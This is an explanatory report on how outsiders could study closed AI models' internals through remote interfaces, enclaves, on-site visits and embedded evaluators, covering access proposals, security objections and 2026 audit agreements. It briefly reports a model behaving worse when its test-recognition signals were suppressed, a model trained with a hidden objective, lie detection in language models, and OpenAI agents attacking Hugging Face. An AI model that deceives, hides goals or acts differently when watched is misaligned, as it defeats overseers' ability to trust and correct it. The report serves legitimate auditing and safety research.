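Anyone who has a closed model's weights can use most of the methods described so far. In practice, that has meant the developer's own staff, who publish some of what they find. Outsiders could do similar work without a copy of the weights if the developer let them run experiments on the model.

### What developers publish about their own models

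The best-known internal study of a closed model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. For one prompt at a time, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the transcoder's features influence one another and the answer. They changed some of those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as they expected from the graph. The account of how Claude adds 36 and 59 comes from this work. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

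An attribution graph describes activations on a particular prompt, so it can show which intermediate results led to "95" but not which weights Claude needs in order to add. Other published analyses also concern activations. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with its release in 2025), Anthropic's staff suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the model then behaved worse in some tests. The July 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues deals with representations that a model can put into words. Google DeepMind's study of Chinchilla came closer to locating a capability in the weights, because it identified particular attention heads, but it did so only for answering multiple-choice questions.

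Outsiders can check the methods behind these findings more easily than the findings themselves. Anyone can use public software to draw attribution graphs for small open-weight models, but confirming that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two paths would require access to that model's internals.

### Experiments on weights that stay with the developer

A developer could let outsiders request interventions through an interface. The outsider would specify which parts of the model to switch off and which questions to ask it, and the developer's servers would run the experiment and return only the results. NDIF already provides a service like this for open-weight models, but it lets researchers read activations, which a developer of a closed model would probably restrict.

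Bair and colleagues' search for mathematics heads would require the developer to return only 100 accuracies through such an interface, one for each run. The developer could hide which layer each head is in by giving the heads random labels, because each head is one column in the regression and the order of the columns makes no difference. The outsider might then learn that heads 212 and 840 matter most for arithmetic and what else fails without them, but not that both are in the middle layers.

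Kum and colleagues' search for single weights could work remotely too, although the outsider would never see a weight:

1. The outsider sends samples of code and of general text.
2. The server computes an importance score for every weight, selects the capability region and keeps the list to itself.
3. The server sets those weights to zero in a temporary copy of the model and runs the tests.
4. It repeats the tests with a control set of similar weights, and returns both sets of scores.

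The outsider would learn how large the region is and how specific it is to programming. Weight Patching could work the same way if the developer had kept the model from before fine-tuning. Parameter decomposition is a poor fit because the components add up to almost the whole weight matrix, so anyone who received them all would nearly have the weights.

An outsider who sees only scores has to trust that the developer ran the requested experiment. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could spot swapped responses from small classifiers. Auditors who saw only the final decision scored about 0.50, no better than chance, where 1 is perfect. Seeing the raw score behind the decision added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. A language model's accuracy after an ablation is a different kind of evidence, but a developer could falsify it just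 as easily.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, would solve part of this problem. The hardware can certify which program is running inside. The developer and the outsider first approve the program. The developer then loads the weights, the outsider loads the test questions, and the program releases only the agreed results. This also protects the questions, which the developer could otherwise use for training. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer instead proves mathematically that a result came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that both tools must become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them. Existing enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

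Outsiders could instead work at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines. This could allow every method, including parameter decomposition, but time might be short. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for six days. Sun and colleagues' exact test of every neuron in one small model took nearly that long. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators also had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

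Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, with some of the access employees have, and can change their plans as they learn more.

| Route | Where the outsider works | Localisation methods it could permit |
|---|---|---|
| Interface for approved interventions | Remotely | Removing heads, neurons or hidden sets of weights; activation patching; Weight Patching |
| Secure enclave | Remotely, through a program both sides have approved | The same, with proof of which program ran, but at higher cost |
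| On-site visit | At the developer's offices | All methods in principle, within the time and hardware available |
| Embedded evaluator | At the developer's offices, for weeks or months | All methods in principle, including comparisons of checkpoints during training, if the agreement covers them |

### Two proposals from January 2026

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and a minimum amount of time.

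| Level | Access to the model | Time | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, including the model's written reasoning, from versions with and without safeguards | At least 20 working days | None |
| AL2 | Also output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | At least 20 working days | None |
| AL3 | Also activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function | More than 20 working days | Heads, neurons and other parts |

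AL1 lets evaluators query "model checkpoints", which are versions of the model from different points in training, but it does not give them the weights of those versions. Even under AL3, the model can stay on the developer's servers. Researchers could do ablation and activation patching, but they would still need the developer to subtract one set of weights from another.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach of frontier companies and AL3 experimental. In January 2026 they wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Time was also short for the safety organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, which had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

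The other proposal, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence an audit can provide. They regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, would require more non-public information and less reliance on what a company says about itself. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, presumably including the kind of false report that an interface makes possible. Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

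They want auditors to have access to staff, model internals, training processes and records of decisions, in proportion to the purpose of the audit. A company could share highly sensitive material with only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary.

Both proposals are about safety. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon may not care which attention heads it uses. Researchers could use the same access to find out which weights are responsible for a capability such as arithmetic, but a company that accepts the case for an audit has not necessarily agreed to that research.

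### How much each kind of access helps

Goyal and colleagues can estimate how much extra data would make up for limited access by comparing combinations of access, queries and auditor size that perform equally well. A company could then offer more queries instead of more access.

In a test of lie detection in four language models, auditors needed far fewer examples when they had access to the models' internals. Auditors with 3,000 examples but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average. Those with only 100 examples and the hidden layer nearest the output scored 0.92. With that layer and 3,000 examples, they scored 0.98, and each deeper layer then added 0.01 or less. However, auditors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

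Two earlier experiments that Goyal and colleagues cite also had mixed results. In one, from 2025, teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to the interface failed. In the other, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that did not.

Access to one hidden layer may be enough to detect familiar kinds of lie, because a lie detector only has to read information that is present in the activations. Localisation requires changing parts throughout the model and observing what fails, so access to the last layer would help very little. Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data for future work, and nobody seems to have measured how a search for capabilities gets worse as access is reduced.

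### Developers' objections

The most serious worry is that someone could steal the weights. A stolen copy would carry all the risks of an open release, even though no one had decided to accept them. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can use many white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For work on site, they suggest precautions from other industries, such as screening staff, setting accounts to expire, logging every action and banning wireless connections on outside devices.

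Keeping the files on the server is not sufficient if the answers reveal what they contain. Activations can do this, as explained earlier, and gradients can do it even faster. If a layer computes $y = Wx$, the gradient of its output $y_i$ with respect to its input is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x} = (W_{i1},\ W_{i2},\ \dots,\ W_{in})$$

which is row $i$ of the weight matrix. An outsider who could request this gradient for every output would have the whole matrix. Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering a model's parameters in ways like this, and accept that white-box access carries the greatest security risk.

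The reply is to limit what comes back. In Bair and colleagues' search, each run produces one of 101 possible results, from 0 to 100 correct answers. The complete search therefore returns at most

$$100 \times \log_2 101 \approx 666 \text{ bits}$$

of information, less than this sentence takes up in a computer's memory. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 128 billion bits. However cleverly an outsider chose the experiments, 666 bits could not reveal more than a minute fraction of them, and copying the model this way would take billions of runs. Returning one importance score per head, instead of the gradient itself, would limit the leak in a similar way. Objections about reconstruction therefore apply strongly to raw activations and gradients, but hardly at all to an interface that returns only a limited number of scores.

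Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the most valuable ones can be very short. A few bits are enough to reveal the number of layers or whether a model uses a new kind of attention. Charnock and colleagues note that even output probabilities can reveal the size of a model's internal vectors. Labeling the heads randomly would hide their positions, but an outsider would still learn that the model has heads and roughly how many matter.

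Evaluators can also leak secrets from memory. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take what they learned to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such measures make leaks less likely, but they also give the company more control over its evaluators. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret can also be relevant to how risky its model is. For localisation this overlap is almost complete, because any finding about which part of a model does what also describes how the model works.

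Finally, outside access takes up scarce staff time. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards, so that each project does not start with a long negotiation, and a single employee to coordinate the work. These measures would help with routine tests, but an interface for interventions would probably also need new engineering, because companies build the systems that run their models for speed, not for switching off attention heads. The first such interface would be expensive to build, but every later study could use it.

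### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in giving regulators access to closed models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access through an interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

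The wording of Article 92 seems broad enough to cover experiments on a model's internals, though it does not mention weights or activations. The Commission would also need a reason related to compliance or systemic risk, so a researcher could not use the article just to find out where a model does arithmetic.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for these models also promise external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as requiring at least AL1. They think the code allows white-box access as a more innovative practice but doesn't require it.

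In the United States, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require audits of frontier AI companies. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal. California's SB 53 is already law, but it requires developers to report only narrowly defined critical safety incidents, and the Hugging Face breach did not count as one.

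In late September at the White House, executives of six companies signed a document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary and says the document signalled no government regulation for now. An auditor can assess a company's safety practices without looking inside its models.

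### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic's evaluators would observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

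The first detailed arrangement followed in October, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). These terms are much better than those of June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface. METR could see the model's unedited written reasoning, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

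Under the agreement, METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The last exclusion matters for localisation, because someone who does not know how a model's layers fit together cannot say which part to switch off, and would have to rely on Anthropic's staff to choose and label the parts. Employee-level access also does not necessarily include the weights, because a company can restrict access to them even among its own employees.

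On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, outsiders receive access to checkpoints, source code, training data and staff, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. This could be more than Anthropic grants, because source code normally reveals the architecture. The individual agreements are narrower, however:

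- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can put prompts to checkpoints from that run.
- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests.
- Goodfire analyses the internals of models during training.

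In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors cannot read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits who they can talk to. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property.

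### The first outsiders inside a closed model

Goodfire's arrangement is the closest of these to the research described in earlier sections. Goodfire is the company behind VPD, Braun and colleagues' version of parameter decomposition. Its researchers will work at OpenAI with the company's own interpretability tools. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that they receive internal signals from training runs and will analyse a model's internal computations to find problems that ordinary monitoring might miss, which Goodfire calls model forensics.

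This is the clearest documented case of outsiders getting access to the internals of a closed frontier model, and judging by Charnock and colleagues' January account, such access would have been new. It is still unclear how deep the access goes. Mother Jones criticises the phrase "deep access" as vague, and signals from a training run could mean activations, gradients, changes in the weights or only summaries of them. An agreement to monitor training for unwanted behaviour also does not commit anyone to finding out which weights are responsible for which capabilities.

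Goodfire is also less independent than an auditor should be. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some of them. The arrangement looks much like contract work to thezvi. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company in 2026, but the talks failed. Anthropic invested a million dollars in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire hopes to sell its technology to several developers.

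Commercial ties matter less when outsiders locate capabilities than when they judge safety, because OpenAI has no obvious interest in whether arithmetic depends on two heads or two hundred. But if Goodfire published only the cases in which its tools worked, other researchers would overestimate how well the methods carry over to large models. Goodfire could prevent this by announcing its predictions before the experiments, starting with those about mathematics heads in the previous section. Testing them would take a few hundred runs of school-level word problems, and OpenAI could publish the resulting accuracies without disclosing any weights.
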